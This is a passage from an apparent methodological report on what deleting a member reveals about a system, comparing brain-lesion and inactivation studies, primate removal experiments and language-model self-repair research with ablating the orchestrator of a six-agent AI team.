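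Neither study shows much about a particular leader. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions of individual heads of government and found that few were statistically significant. An experimenter with a team of AI agents has an advantage here, because they can remove the same leader from the same team a hundred times.

### Keeping the place and removing the target

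*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that deletion measures the value of an agent's presence, not of its message. After a deletion, later agents read a blank in place of the message. The intact team would almost never produce that blank, so the later agents are working in unfamiliar conditions, and more runs do not reduce the resulting error. Chen and colleagues instead replace the message with another that the same agent might have written, and rerun everything after it. This is a good way to compare messages, but the alternatives all come from an agent with the same instructions, so the method cannot show what happens when that agent is gone.

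An older approach keeps the agent but makes it inactive. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021), a study of agents that learn by trial and error, compared excluding a member by having it do nothing, act at random, or take another agent's action. On average, scores differed by 73 reward units between doing nothing and taking another agent's action, but by only about 20 between the two active methods. The paper recommends inaction because the other methods add harmful actions of their own. If an orchestrator did nothing, however, the messages would stop.

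The closest precedent for a better method involves a tool. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, studied an agent that answers questions from a database. One of its tools translates requests into database queries. The translated queries are also the only place where the agent can see the real names of the tables and columns. Deleting the tool therefore removes both the translation and the names. Khoeurn and colleagues added a third condition, a read-only lookup that supplies the names and translates nothing. The effect of deletion then splits into two parts:

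full − deleted = (full − lookup) + (lookup − deleted).

On one set of tasks, the agent succeeded 64.8% of the time with the translator, 58.2% with nothing in its place and 83.1% with the lookup. Having the names raised success by 24.9 percentage points, but using the translator instead of the lookup lowered it by 18.3. Deleting the translator therefore showed only the net difference of 6.6 points, which was too small to be statistically significant.

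In another test, Khoeurn and colleagues replaced all the names in the databases with meaningless codes, so that the agent could no longer guess them. Deleting the translator now reduced success from 79.0% to 22.2%, but success was 87.4% with the lookup. An experimenter who had only tried deletion would probably have called the translator indispensable. Khoeurn and colleagues describe such a tool as "necessary, not unique".

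A *neutral stand-in* would do the same for a member of a team. It keeps the member's place and message traffic but has no target of its own. This report proposes the method; a search found no study that had used it on an orchestrator. In the six-agent team, the stand-in could be a short script that prompts each worker to continue with its part, forwards every message to the others and joins their outputs into one file. It would have the orchestrator's permissions, including permission to overwrite files, but no description of the intended outcome, and it would never check the work.

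Suppose persistence is 0.75 with the stand-in. Of the total loss of 0.82, 0.15 then comes from losing what the orchestrator did beyond passing messages, and 0.67 comes from leaving its place empty. Most of the ability to return to the usual outcome must have remained elsewhere, perhaps in the workers' instructions, in a plan file or in the way the workers' habits combine.

If persistence is only 0.10, the empty place accounts for just 0.02. That would be much better evidence against the orchestrator being a mere go-between than deletion can provide. But the script also lacks the orchestrator's skill at dividing up work and noticing errors, so the target may not be what is missing. If the team with the script still converts files in about 95 of 100 control runs, the script coordinates well enough for routine work, and poor coordination becomes a less likely explanation for the loss.

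Neutrality is difficult to achieve. A script that repeated the orchestrator's earlier assignments would bring the target back in pieces, and a language model in the same position might infer it from the workers' messages. The experimenter should also check how closely the traffic matches. Khoeurn and colleagues counted the column names that the agent saw, and in one set of tests the average was 19.7 with either the translator or the lookup. The equivalent for a team is to compare how many messages each worker receives, how long they are and who sent them. The match cannot be complete, because an orchestrator's messages may contain the very target that the stand-in is supposed to lack. (Giving the leader a different target is a separate experiment.)

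| What the experimenter does | Question it answers | Typical false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the member | How does the team perform with an empty place? | The member itself did whatever the team can no longer do |
| Deletes the member and enters zero if the team cannot run | Can the program run without it? | The member was important to the goal |
| Asks a language model to imagine the absence | What would a reader of the transcripts expect? | The others would have managed |
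| Runs the same role on a different model | Does it matter which model fills the role? | The role is unimportant |
| Rewrites the member's prompt | Would better instructions improve the result? | A member that gains little contributes little |
| Observes a successor taking over | Does the outcome depend on who leads? | The group does not need a leader |
| Puts in a neutral stand-in | Are the place and its traffic enough for persistence? | Anything still missing must be the target |

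## Checking whether the removal disrupted the members that remain

Inferring where the goal resides from the orchestrator's deletion assumes that the five workers still function as before. If the deletion also disabled some of them, part of the fall in persistence from 0.90 to 0.08 comes from losing work they could otherwise have done, and the experimenter cannot attribute the whole fall to the missing orchestrator. Neurologists call this kind of effect *diaschisis*, a loss of function in intact parts of the brain caused by damage to a distant part connected to them.

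In 1875, before the term "diaschisis" existed, Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard suggested that some of what patients lose after a brain lesion is due to its effects at a distance. According to *Diaschisis* (Carrera and Tononi, 2014), Jean-Martin Charcot defended localisation against him, and others met the suggestion with condescension or, at best, polite indifference. Constantin von Monakow, who coined the term, was received more respectfully. His 1914 definition consists of a lesion in one place, a loss of excitability somewhere else, an interrupted connection between the two, and an effect that fades with time.

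Carrera and Tononi distinguish four main types. The right-hand column below gives a rough counterpart for a team of agents, by analogy only.

| Type of diaschisis | What happens in the brain | Counterpart in a team |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | An intact distant region uses less energy even when the patient is doing nothing | A worker sits idle |
| Functional | An intact region responds abnormally when a task or stimulus activates it | A worker answers simple questions but fails at repairs |
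| Connectional | The coupling between two areas of one network changes | Two workers stop exchanging drafts |
| Connectomal | The organisation of the brain's connections as a whole changes | The whole pattern of who writes to whom shifts |

For fifty years after von Monakow, clinicians used diaschisis too freely, to explain any symptom that the lesion itself could not. Some of those symptoms probably came from swelling. When brain scanning let researchers look at the distant regions directly, they found that distant effects often matched the symptoms after damage deep in the brain. One patient with a small stroke in the thalamus, a relay station below the cortex, had severe amnesia, and a scan showed reduced sugar consumption in a part of the cortex that the stroke had not damaged. After damage to the cortex itself, distant changes were common but rarely explained the patient's symptoms.

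The best-known example is a drop in blood flow and metabolism in one half of the cerebellum after damage to the opposite half of the cerebrum. Carrera and Tononi knew of no definite symptom that the drop caused. Sheng, Jia and Naeije (2026), in *Diaschisis as Cerebello-Cortical Loop Dysfunction in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, cite newer work in which patients did worse if it persisted. So even after showing that an intact part has become less active, a researcher needs separate evidence that this explains the loss.

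An intact part may also look normal until it has to do something difficult. *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage* (Chamanzar, Freud and colleagues, 2025) describes SM, a man who injured his head in a car accident at 18. His lesion is about one cubic centimetre and lies on the right side of the brain, but he had such severe trouble recognising objects that damage on both sides at first seemed likely. He could name 61% of ordinary pictures, compared with 97% for healthy people. When the experimenters cut each picture into four squares and rearranged them, he named 9% and healthy people named about 80%.

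Earlier scans had shown that the matching area on SM's undamaged left side responded normally when he only looked at objects but abnormally when he had to tell them apart. Chamanzar and colleagues found weakened responses on the left when SM was 47, nearly three decades after the accident, so the fading von Monakow described is at most a tendency.

### Silencing a brain area and destroying it

If diaschisis usually fades, a brain area should look more important just after its loss than a week later. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found an extreme case of this in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*.

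Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a drink of water. Each rat settled on its own precise sequence of paw movements. A trial counted as successful if the interval was within 20% of the target, or between 560 and 840 milliseconds. The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side opposite the preferred paw. The rats' success rate dropped sharply and their movements lost their usual form. Two of the rats later received larger injections, after which they made only a few single presses and earned no water.

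Lesion inference would put the skill in the motor cortex, but the same laboratory had already destroyed that area in other rats, and they performed as well as ever when tested five to ten days later. The destroyed region was far larger than the region the drug reached. In one rat, a weak dose of muscimol ruined performance, but when the experimenters later destroyed its motor cortex, it was pressing the lever as it always had ten days afterward.

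Zebra finches showed the same discrepancy. A male finch learns one courtship song and repeats it with little variation. A brain area called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and a smaller area called Nif sends signals to HVC. When Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, the birds began singing again two days later, with much the same songs as before. When they silenced Nif with muscimol in five other birds, the birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young finches, or of adults that have lost HVC.

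The drug might have leaked into HVC. To check, the experimenters injected the same amount at a point outside Nif and closer to HVC, and the song did not change.

They next recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current. In four birds the current destroyed more than 80% of Nif. Activity in HVC fell sharply at once, although HVC itself was undamaged, and then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours. If the recovery was exponential, about 63% of the lost activity was back after 3.4 hours and 95% after ten. The birds resumed singing after about an hour, and some of their early attempts were badly degraded. By the second day the song was reliably back to normal, and by the third the pattern of activity in HVC differed from the original by no more than its ordinary drift. Across all the birds, including those in which the current had missed much of Nif, those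 with more damage to Nif tended to show a bigger change in HVC.

To explain why HVC would fail and then recover, Otchy and colleagues modelled it as a chain of neurons in which each link sets off the next. In an example with made-up numbers, a neuron might need 10 units of input to fire and get 7 from the previous link and 4 from Nif. Without Nif, it gets only 7, so the song breaks off there. But many neurons adjust their sensitivity when their activity falls. Once this neuron's threshold falls to 6.5, the previous link can set it off alone and the whole song runs again. The order of the links, which determines the song, was in HVC throughout.

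The model predicts that songs will at first break off early and run slowly, and the birds' songs did both before returning to normal. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same recovery. They also could not trace the cause in the rats, because nobody had yet identified the circuits that carry out the lever-pressing skill.

The competing interpretation, which had been the usual one until then, is that temporary silencing shows what the area does, and that after a permanent lesion the rest of the brain learns to do without it. Temporary silencing would then be the cleaner experiment, because it leaves no time for relearning. The main evidence against this interpretation is that the rats and the birds with lesions on both sides had no chance to practise before they were tested, and still produced their own individual movements and songs. It would be strange for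 an animal to relearn a skill in exactly its old form without performing it once.

Otchy and colleagues describe the result using a distinction from genetics. A part has a *permissive role* if the behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it. A part has an *instructive role* if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif and the motor cortex appear to be permissive for skills that have already been learned. They can be instructive during learning, since rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever sequence and young finches need Nif to learn a song by imitation.

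An orchestrator could change roles in the same way, though this is an argument by analogy. It might give every worker the target in the first five minutes and afterwards only tell them to continue. Deleting it before the start would leave the workers with no target, whereas if it were deleted halfway through, they would know the target but no longer be told to continue. Persistence might fall to 0.08 in both cases, so experimenters should at least report when they deleted the orchestrator, and preferably try deleting it at more than one point in the run.

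### Why a double dissociation can still mislead

Neurologists usually trust a double dissociation more than any other pattern of loss. In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) tested whether it is reliable by simulating the network that links the thalamus and the cortex. They damaged elements of the network, tracked how the loss of activity spread, and applied every type of inference that researchers had used to assign functions to places. Every type, including double dissociation, readily led to functions being assigned to the wrong place.

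A small invented network shows how this can happen. Area P produces speech but stops working without a steady signal from area A. Area Q handles understanding and depends on area B in the same way. If A is destroyed, the patient stops speaking but still understands. If B is destroyed, the patient still talks but no longer understands. This is a perfect double dissociation between A and B, yet their only role in language is to keep P and Q working. The pattern shows that speech and understanding depend on different things, but not that the damaged areas carry out either one.

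Real networks are less tidy than this one. Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*, describe the effects of a lesion as depending "sensitively, often unpredictably" on its site. An intact area can also stay active after it has been cut off. *Brain disconnections link structural connectivity with function and behaviour* (Thiebaut de Schotten, Foulon and Nachev, 2020), an analysis of 1,333 strokes, makes the point that an area can no longer support behaviour once it has lost either its input or its output. Likewise, a worker in a team might make every repair correctly but save it where no other agent looks.

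In a simple model network, Young and colleagues could still work out from lesion effects which structures contributed to which functions, provided that they first defined "function" mathematically and knew how the structures were connected. They consider knowledge of the connections necessary but not sufficient. An experimenter with a team of AI agents can know the connections much more fully than a neurologist can, because the program's message log records every message's sender and recipient.

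### When a second lesion restores the behaviour

In 1966 James Sprague reported an experiment on cats that is very hard to reconcile with ordinary lesion inference. When he removed a large part of the visual cortex on one side of the brain, the cats stopped responding to anything in the opposite half of their field of view. He then removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the eyes and head, on the opposite side of the brain from the first lesion, and the cats began to respond again on the side where they had seemed blind. Cutting the fibres between the two colliculi also restored responses. *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* describes the recovery as partial.

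Sprague proposed that the colliculus on the damaged side had been intact but suppressed. The cortical lesion deprived it of its normal input, while signals from the other side of the midbrain continued to inhibit it. The second operation removed that inhibition. Later accounts differ on the details. *On the Application of Developmental Cognitive Neuroscience in Educational Environments* traces the inhibition mainly to a neighbouring structure whose fibres cross between the colliculi, whereas *Seeing without a Scene* treats it as part of a wider pattern in which each half of the brain normally inhibits the other. Something similar may occur in people. *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood* reports an adult with a midbrain tumour who ignored everything on the left until further damage to a superior colliculus corrected this.

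*Models of paradoxical lesion effects and rules of inference* (Young, Hilgetag and Scannell, 1999) reproduces such effects in models of the orienting system and uses them to explain why neither single nor double dissociations are reliable. Lesion inference from the first operation alone would place the cats' ability to turn toward things they see in the visual cortex. But the cats partly regained this ability after losing more of the brain. Whatever carries it out must therefore have survived the first operation, and the original deficit arose at least partly because one intact structure was suppressing another. The cortex probably still contributed something, since the cats did not recover fully.

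A second removal is more informative if the behaviour comes back, because the remaining parts must then be capable of it. If the behaviour doesn't return, the ability may be gone, or the experimenter may have removed the wrong thing.

### Why well-connected parts attract blame

Removing a part with many connections can disturb the others in many ways, so that part will tend to look important whatever its function. Neuroscientists debated a related problem in a method called *lesion network mapping* for much of 2026.

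Researchers use this method to try to explain why damage in different places can cause the same symptom. They start from a reference map of connections, based on brain scans of about a thousand healthy people. Two areas count as connected if their activity rises and falls together. For each patient, the researchers look up which areas are connected to the site of the lesion. They then overlay the results for all patients with a given symptom and look for areas connected to nearly every lesion. They conclude that these areas form the network behind the symptom. More than 200 papers have used the method since 2015, and at least seven clinical trials rely on it.

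In January van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that the procedure reduces to a simple sum. Let *C*(*i*, *r*) be the strength of the connection between areas *i* and *r* in the reference map. Apart from a constant factor, the result for area *r* is

map(*r*) = Σ *C*(*i*, *r*),

added up over the damaged areas *i*. If the lesions are scattered so widely that they hit every area once, map(*r*) is just the total strength of *r*'s connections. The symptom has dropped out of the formula.

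This problem can arise with only a few lesions. A hypothetical brain has four ordinary areas, A to D, and one hub. The hub has a connection of 0.6 with each area, and the areas have connections of 0.1 with each other. One disease damages A in some patients and B in others, and averaging the patients' connectivity maps gives 0.6 for the hub and 0.1 for C and D. Another disease damages C or D, and the average map gives 0.6 for the hub and 0.1 for A and B. Both diseases appear to involve the hub, although neither damages it.

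Van den Heuvel and colleagues reanalysed 102 published maps and found that 78 significantly resembled the map of total connection strength. Some well-connected regions, such as the insula, appeared in as many as 74% of the maps, for conditions as different as migraine, addiction and schizophrenia. When the researchers moved the lesions to random places, several of the maps hardly changed.

Users of the method replied that they knew about the problem and had ways to handle it. In The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, Aaron Boes, one of the method's developers, recommends comparing patients with a well-matched group whose maps share the same unspecific pattern. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox reanalysed their own data and found that the maps differed between conditions. Siddiqi complained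 that the critics had not applied the usual test for this, which compares lesions that cause the symptom with lesions that cause other symptoms.

The critics had discussed that test and considered it nearly worthless. A large mixture of lesions from other conditions is close to a random scatter, so its map again shows little except total connection strength. In their simulations, sets of artificial lesions that overlapped only slightly passed the standard combination of tests 64% of the time.

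In May 2026, Cui, Zhu and colleagues proposed a better comparison in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each set of lesions to random positions 10,000 times, keeping the lesions' sizes, shapes and overlap, and made a map each time. These maps give every area its own baseline. A hub scores highly on random lesions too, so it has to score even higher on the real ones to count as part of a symptom's network.

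By this standard, 40 lesions that cause visual deficits mapped to the visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that supplies it. Forty-three lesions that cause amnesia mapped to the hippocampus and the cingulate cortex, and 20 that cause stuttering mapped to the putamen. No region met the standard for migraine, for a mixture of 100 lesions from different conditions, or for 100 artificial lesions. The migraine result is weak evidence of absence because it comes from only 11 lesions. The amnesia result is encouraging because Scoville and Milner had arrived at the hippocampus by a different method.

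The critics were right about most of the maps as published. They had tried random lesions as a baseline themselves, and 70 of the 78 maps they could test that way failed. But Luca Cocchi, one of the critics, called the method "probably not salvageable", which now looks too strong.

These maps implicate the hub even though it was not damaged, whereas the orchestrator is implicated after a real deletion. By analogy, though, the deletion experiment also needs a baseline for how far persistence would fall if the experimenter deleted any agent in so central a position. One way to measure this is to reroute all messages through worker 3, including the orchestrator's, check that persistence is still about 0.90, and then delete worker 3. If persistence falls to 0.10, losing the agent in the central position is enough to cause a collapse, and the original fall to 0.08 is almost no evidence of what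 else the orchestrator did. If it falls only to 0.60, deleting the orchestrator removed something more than a junction.

### Removing the monkeys that police fights

Removal can also disturb the remaining members of an animal group. *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies* (Flack, Krakauer and de Waal, 2005) describes an experiment on a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques. A few high-ranking monkeys did most of the policing, which means breaking up fights between others. The researchers temporarily removed three high-ranking males who did much of this work and observed the other 81.

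Conflict and aggression went up, friendly contact went down, and the monkeys reconciled less often after fights. A second paper on the removals, *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (Flack, Girvan and colleagues, 2006), looked at who groomed, played and sat with whom. The monkeys had fewer partners without the policing males.

The rise in fighting is easy to explain, because the animals that stopped fights were gone. The change in grooming and play is closer to diaschisis, because monkeys can groom each other without policing and all 81 presumably still knew how. A plausible explanation is that approaching a less familiar monkey is riskier when nobody will intervene if it goes wrong. If so, the males had a permissive role in the group's social life, and its friendliness did not reside in them.

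The removals were temporary, so they resemble the muscimol injections more than the lesions. They show how the group behaves soon after losing its police. A group that had lost them permanently might eventually have settled down.

### Checks on the five workers

None of these experiments involved AI agents, so the checks that follow rest on analogy.

The most direct check is to test each worker alone. After deleting the orchestrator, the experimenter gives a worker a damaged file, tells it exactly what the file should contain, and asks for a repair. A freshly started copy of the worker would almost certainly succeed, because the language model inside it has not changed. But the deletion may have changed the worker's situation, such as the last message it received, the reply it is waiting for or the files it is allowed to open, so the experimenter should test the worker in the state the deletion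 left it in. This is fairly easy in software, because the experimenter can save that state, test a copy and let the original run continue. Otchy and colleagues could not copy a rat's state, and limited each test of an injected rat to ten minutes so that the rat would not have time to adapt.

If a worker could make the repair before the orchestrator was deleted but not afterwards, the deletion has disrupted that worker, and the assumption that the workers function as before is false. SM's case is a reason to make the test about as hard as the repairs in a real run. A worker that can still correct a spelling mistake may be unable to rebuild a corrupted file.

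Direct instructions also supply the target, so success shows only that the worker can do the repair. In a variant without the target, the worker is told only to "carry on with your part". A worker that still restores the file must have the target or know where to find it. Failure is harder to interpret. The orchestrator may have held the only copy, or the worker may have the target but not regard the message as permission to repair anything. There may also be no copy anywhere, as with the two workers who kept a draft at ten pages. Both would fail this test, even though their goal was never in the orchestrator.

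The program's logs show what the workers were doing when a run failed. Say that in 60 of the 92 runs that failed after the deletion, all five workers ended up waiting for a message from the orchestrator, in 20 a worker attempted the right repair and lacked permission to save it, and in 12 the workers stayed busy and missed the outcome. Only those 12 look like a team that has lost its aim. The experimenter can then remove the obstacles by sending each waiting worker a bare go-ahead and giving one of them permission to save files. If persistence rises from 0.08 to 0.70, those two obstacles account for 0.62 of the total loss of 0.82. (A neutral stand-in would clear both at once, but would not reveal which one mattered.)

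Following the team over time, in runs with and without a disturbance, also helps. If the workers depend on the orchestrator's messages to keep going, work should stop soon after the deletion, even when nothing has gone wrong with the files. If the orchestrator's job was to notice and correct errors, an undisturbed team should carry on normally and fail only once an error occurs.

Late recovery also matters, because some programs let an agent proceed on its own if no reply arrives within, say, an hour. A team of such agents might have a persistence of 0.08 when scored after thirty minutes and 0.65 when scored the next day, much like the finches. Such a recovery suggests that the workers had what they needed, unless one of them had taken over the orchestrator's job in the meantime. A lack of recovery is weaker evidence in a team than in a brain, because neurons adjust their sensitivity by themselves,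 while an agent not programmed to stop waiting may wait forever with its target intact.

The last check copies Sprague by deleting a second member. One worker might be a reviewer that reverses any change the orchestrator has not approved. Once the orchestrator is deleted, nothing gets approved, so the reviewer undoes every repair the other four workers make. If the experimenter then deletes the reviewer too, persistence might rise from 0.08 to 0.70. Four agents would then be doing what five could not, so the group must have kept its ability to steer toward the outcome after the orchestrator was deleted.

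With five workers, there are only five second removals to try, which takes 500 runs at 100 runs each. The experimenter should also remove the reviewer while the orchestrator is still in place. If that raises persistence too, for instance from 0.90 to 0.97, the reviewer was a hindrance even with the orchestrator present, though so small a gain could hardly account for a jump from 0.08 to 0.70. If no second removal helps, the workers may still be interfering with one another in a way that takes two further removals to undo.

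## Checking whether the remaining members compensated

An experimenter who overlooks disruption attributes too much to the missing member. *Compensation*, in which the remaining members take over what the missing one did, can lead to the opposite error because it hides what that member normally does. Suppose that someone deletes the orchestrator from the six-agent team and persistence falls only from 0.90 to 0.87. That difference of three runs in 100 could easily be chance, but it doesn't show that the orchestrator had nothing to do with the goal. The orchestrator may have done all the steering until it was deleted, after which another agent took over.

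The team could have compensated in several ways, which leave different traces in its logs:

- A spare was already at work. Worker 2 has the target and has been correcting errors alongside the orchestrator all along. After the deletion it does what it always did, and persistence never dips.
- A backup switched on. Worker 2's instructions tell it to take charge if the orchestrator is silent for ten minutes. Before the deletion it corrects nothing, and afterwards every run contains a ten-minute gap.
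- The workers relearned the job. They fail at first, leave notes for one another, and do better from run to run.

If the team had a spare, the orchestrator was one of two agents steering it before the removal, but if a backup took over afterwards or the remaining members relearned the task, the orchestrator may have been the only one.

Animals can also recover by healing from the surgery itself or by solving the task with a different cue, according to Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* They add that rewarding an animal for correct answers while a brain area is silent may teach it another way to solve the task. By the same reasoning, workers that find out how each run ended have more chance to relearn than workers that don't.

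### Removing two parts together

Monkeys have two routes for making the quick eye movements called saccades. One starts in the frontal eye field, an area of the frontal cortex, and the other in the superior colliculus, the midbrain structure that Sprague removed from his cats. Both connect directly to the brainstem circuit that moves the eyes, and electrically stimulating either one triggers saccades. According to *Methods matter*, a monkey that permanently loses one has only temporary trouble with saccades, whereas a monkey that loses both has lasting trouble. Researchers who removed only one at a time, and waited for the animals to recover, would have concluded that neither structure was involved in saccades.

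The frontal eye field does not seem able to take over fully from the superior colliculus straight away. When researchers numbed the colliculus with lidocaine and stimulated the frontal eye field, the eyes moved only about half the time, and their landing points were abnormally variable. *Methods matter* takes this to mean that one structure can stand in for the other only after a delay, while the brain reorganises. Diaschisis could also explain the delay, since the sudden loss of the colliculus may have disturbed the brainstem circuit, much as silencing Nif disturbed HVC in Otchy and colleagues' finches.

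Hearing provides a similar case. Researchers often attribute severe trouble locating sounds to the loss of the primary auditory cortex. But Slonina and colleagues describe an experiment in which a deficit that severe appeared only when both the primary area and a neighbouring one, the dorsal zone, were inactive.

Removing two members together can also mislead, because the removal may destroy something else. In an early experiment on monkeys, removing either the hippocampus or the amygdala only mildly impaired their memory for objects, but removing both impaired it severely, as if each could substitute for the other. The surgeon, though, had to damage nearby cortex to reach them. Later experiments found similar memory loss after damage to that cortex alone, and none when a toxin destroyed the hippocampus and amygdala but spared the cortex. Likewise, deleting two agents might also delete a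 folder that only those two kept open, so the experimenter should check what else disappeared.

In the six-agent team, the experimenter can delete the orchestrator together with each worker in turn. This uses the same 500 runs as the search for a Sprague effect, but the experimenter now looks for a collapse in persistence instead of a recovery. Suppose persistence is 0.87 without the orchestrator, 0.88 without worker 2, and 0.10 without both. Then either agent can keep the team working toward its outcome, and deleting them only one at a time would have wrongly suggested that neither contributed.

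Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, measure this kind of overlap with an interaction score. They take the joint contribution of two parts and subtract what each part contributes when the other is missing. For the orchestrator and worker 2, with the rest of the team in place, the score is

(0.90 − 0.10) − (0.88 − 0.10) − (0.87 − 0.10) = −0.75.

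A negative score means the parts overlap, and a positive score means they achieve more together than separately. Fakhar and Hilgetag average these scores over many combinations of the other parts.

A network of 19 artificial neurons playing the arcade game Space Invaders scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections did no harm, but removing only the connection from neuron 0 back to itself, one of those 11, did more damage than any other single removal.

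Neuron 0 stood for the move "do nothing". Another neuron kept exciting it, and neuron 0's connection to itself limited its activity. When the experimenters cut that self-connection, neuron 0 became so active that the network kept choosing to do nothing. The network played normally again if they also cut the connection that excited neuron 0.

When they averaged over many combinations of removals, neuron 0 ranked as the most important neuron. This ranking needs careful interpretation because it includes networks that had lost many other parts, and the otherwise intact network played just as well without neuron 0. But it did draw attention to a mechanism that removing neurons one by one had missed.

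No other part of the network took over from neuron 0, and the network could not learn to compensate because its connections were fixed. Removing the whole neuron was harmless because it took away both a potential fault and the control on it. The same could happen with an orchestrator whose vague orders cause errors that only it corrects. Deleting it would remove both the errors and the corrections, so persistence would hardly change. Before looking for the agent that took over, an experimenter should therefore check whether the removed member's work still needed doing.

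### Self-repair in language models

Some compensation happens inside a single language model within a fraction of a second. The model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running total, and the final total determines a score for each possible next word. Attention layers bring in information from earlier words, and layers called MLPs process it further.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers one at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model by replacing a layer's output with its output for a different prompt. The model was completing factual statements, such as which sport a named athlete plays. After the removal, a later attention layer often added more to the score of the model's preferred word, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle of the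 stack, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing a layer that had been adding 10 points would then lower the score by only about 3.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the part responsible for the output is the layer that produces it in the intact model or the circuits that compensate when that layer is removed. The intact model seems the right one for deciding where something resides. In that model, the removed layer was supplying the 10 points, and the small loss after its removal is more informative about the rest of the model than about that layer.

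Rushing and Nanda (2024) later looked for the mechanism in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They removed individual attention heads, the components that make up an attention layer, from several families of models as the models processed ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, sometimes overshooting the original score. Perhaps 30% of it came from the way the model divides the running total by a measure of its size before computing the scores. Removing one contribution usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions count for more. Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that self-repair as a whole had a single explanation.

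Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of only removing this signal, the researchers varied its strength λ, from 1 in the intact model to 0 with the signal gone and −1 with the opposite signal in its place. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

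contribution = *b* + γλ.

Suppose that *b* is 0 and γ is −3 for some component. It subtracts 3 points in the intact model, 1.5 when the signal is at half strength, and nothing once the signal is gone. Someone who compared only the intact model with the complete removal would see the component's contribution rise by 3 points and might think it had compensated for the loss, when it had only stopped subtracting. The contribution of a backup that switches on would stay flat while the signal weakened and rise once the signal fell below some level.

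Of the 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those worked against the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. This is good evidence against a hidden switch in this task. Ahmad and colleagues also had a smaller model, GPT-2 Small, complete sentences with the right person's name. Seven of the ten attention heads that their method could reach also followed a straight line, and all seven worked against the signal. It is not known whether the pattern holds when a model writes longer answers. In the true/false task, the researchers examined only components linked to words for truth and falsity.

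The same idea suggests a test for a team, though nobody seems to have tried it. An experimenter could block a quarter of the orchestrator's messages, then half, then three quarters, and count the corrections the workers make. If the count rises steadily, the workers were probably responding to errors all along and now find more of them. A sudden jump suggests one worker has a rule for taking charge.

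### Teams that fill the gap

Designers of agent teams sometimes build in compensation. In the *PublicAgent* experiments, the orchestrator did the missing specialist's work, and a judge model compared the full and reduced teams' reports on 50 questions about public data. How well the orchestrator filled in depended on the language model that ran the team. Against a team without the data-analysis agent, the full team won 96% of the comparisons of factual consistency when both teams ran on OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, but only 42% when they ran on GPT-4o Mini.

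With 50 questions, 42% is not clearly different from an even split. Someone who used only GPT-4o Mini and looked only at factual consistency would have seen no sign that the analysis agent mattered. But the same reports were less complete without it, and the full team won 88% of the comparisons on completeness. An experimenter should measure more than one aspect of the result, because a substitute may manage some parts of a job but not others. The study did not remove the orchestrator, so it doesn't show whether the specialists could have filled in for their leader.

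Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, build a team of agents designed to keep working when it loses members. A small program monitors each agent. If the agent stops responding or keeps producing poor work, a separate meta-agent creates a replacement in the same role. When the experimenters shut down agents at random during a software task, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 71.1%. In MetaGPT, an older system without this protection, it fell from 70.5% to 7.4%.

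When the experimenters removed agents from MA-Mesh, the system filled their roles again, so it would be wrong to conclude that MA-Mesh hardly needs its agents. To find out what a member of such a team contributes, an experimenter would have to switch off the automatic replacement, or at least record when it happened.

A group can also reorganise without anyone having planned for it. Edwin Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes the navigation team of a large ship that lost its gyrocompass while entering harbour. The gyrocompass had let the team read a landmark's true direction from an instrument. After losing it, they could read only the angle between the landmark and the ship's bow, and had to add the magnetic compass heading and corrections for the ship's own magnetism and for the difference between magnetic and true north. To use invented figures, if a landmark was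 40 degrees to the right of the bow, the compass heading was 300 degrees, and the corrections were 2 and 14 degrees, the landmark's true direction was 40 + 300 + 2 + 14 = 356 degrees.

The team tried one arrangement after another in some disorder before settling on a stable way to divide up the additions. Hutchins argues that nobody designed this division of labour. Each person adapted to what the others handed them, and the team was working in the new way before any member could have described it.

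The ship got in safely, so anyone who recorded only the outcome would have found no role for the gyrocompass. The change was visible in how the team worked, and experimenters should look for compensation there too. Hutchins's case involves the loss of an instrument, so it is weaker evidence of how a team copes with losing its leader.

### Silencing the visual cortex sometimes, always, and sometimes again

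A group may recover from a loss because the missing part was never essential, or because something else learned to do its job. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, designed a three-stage experiment to help distinguish these explanations. They studied the primary visual cortex (V1) in mice that licked a spout whenever they saw a striped patch on a screen. The researchers varied the patch's contrast and calculated a detection threshold, which is higher if a mouse needs more contrast to see the patch.

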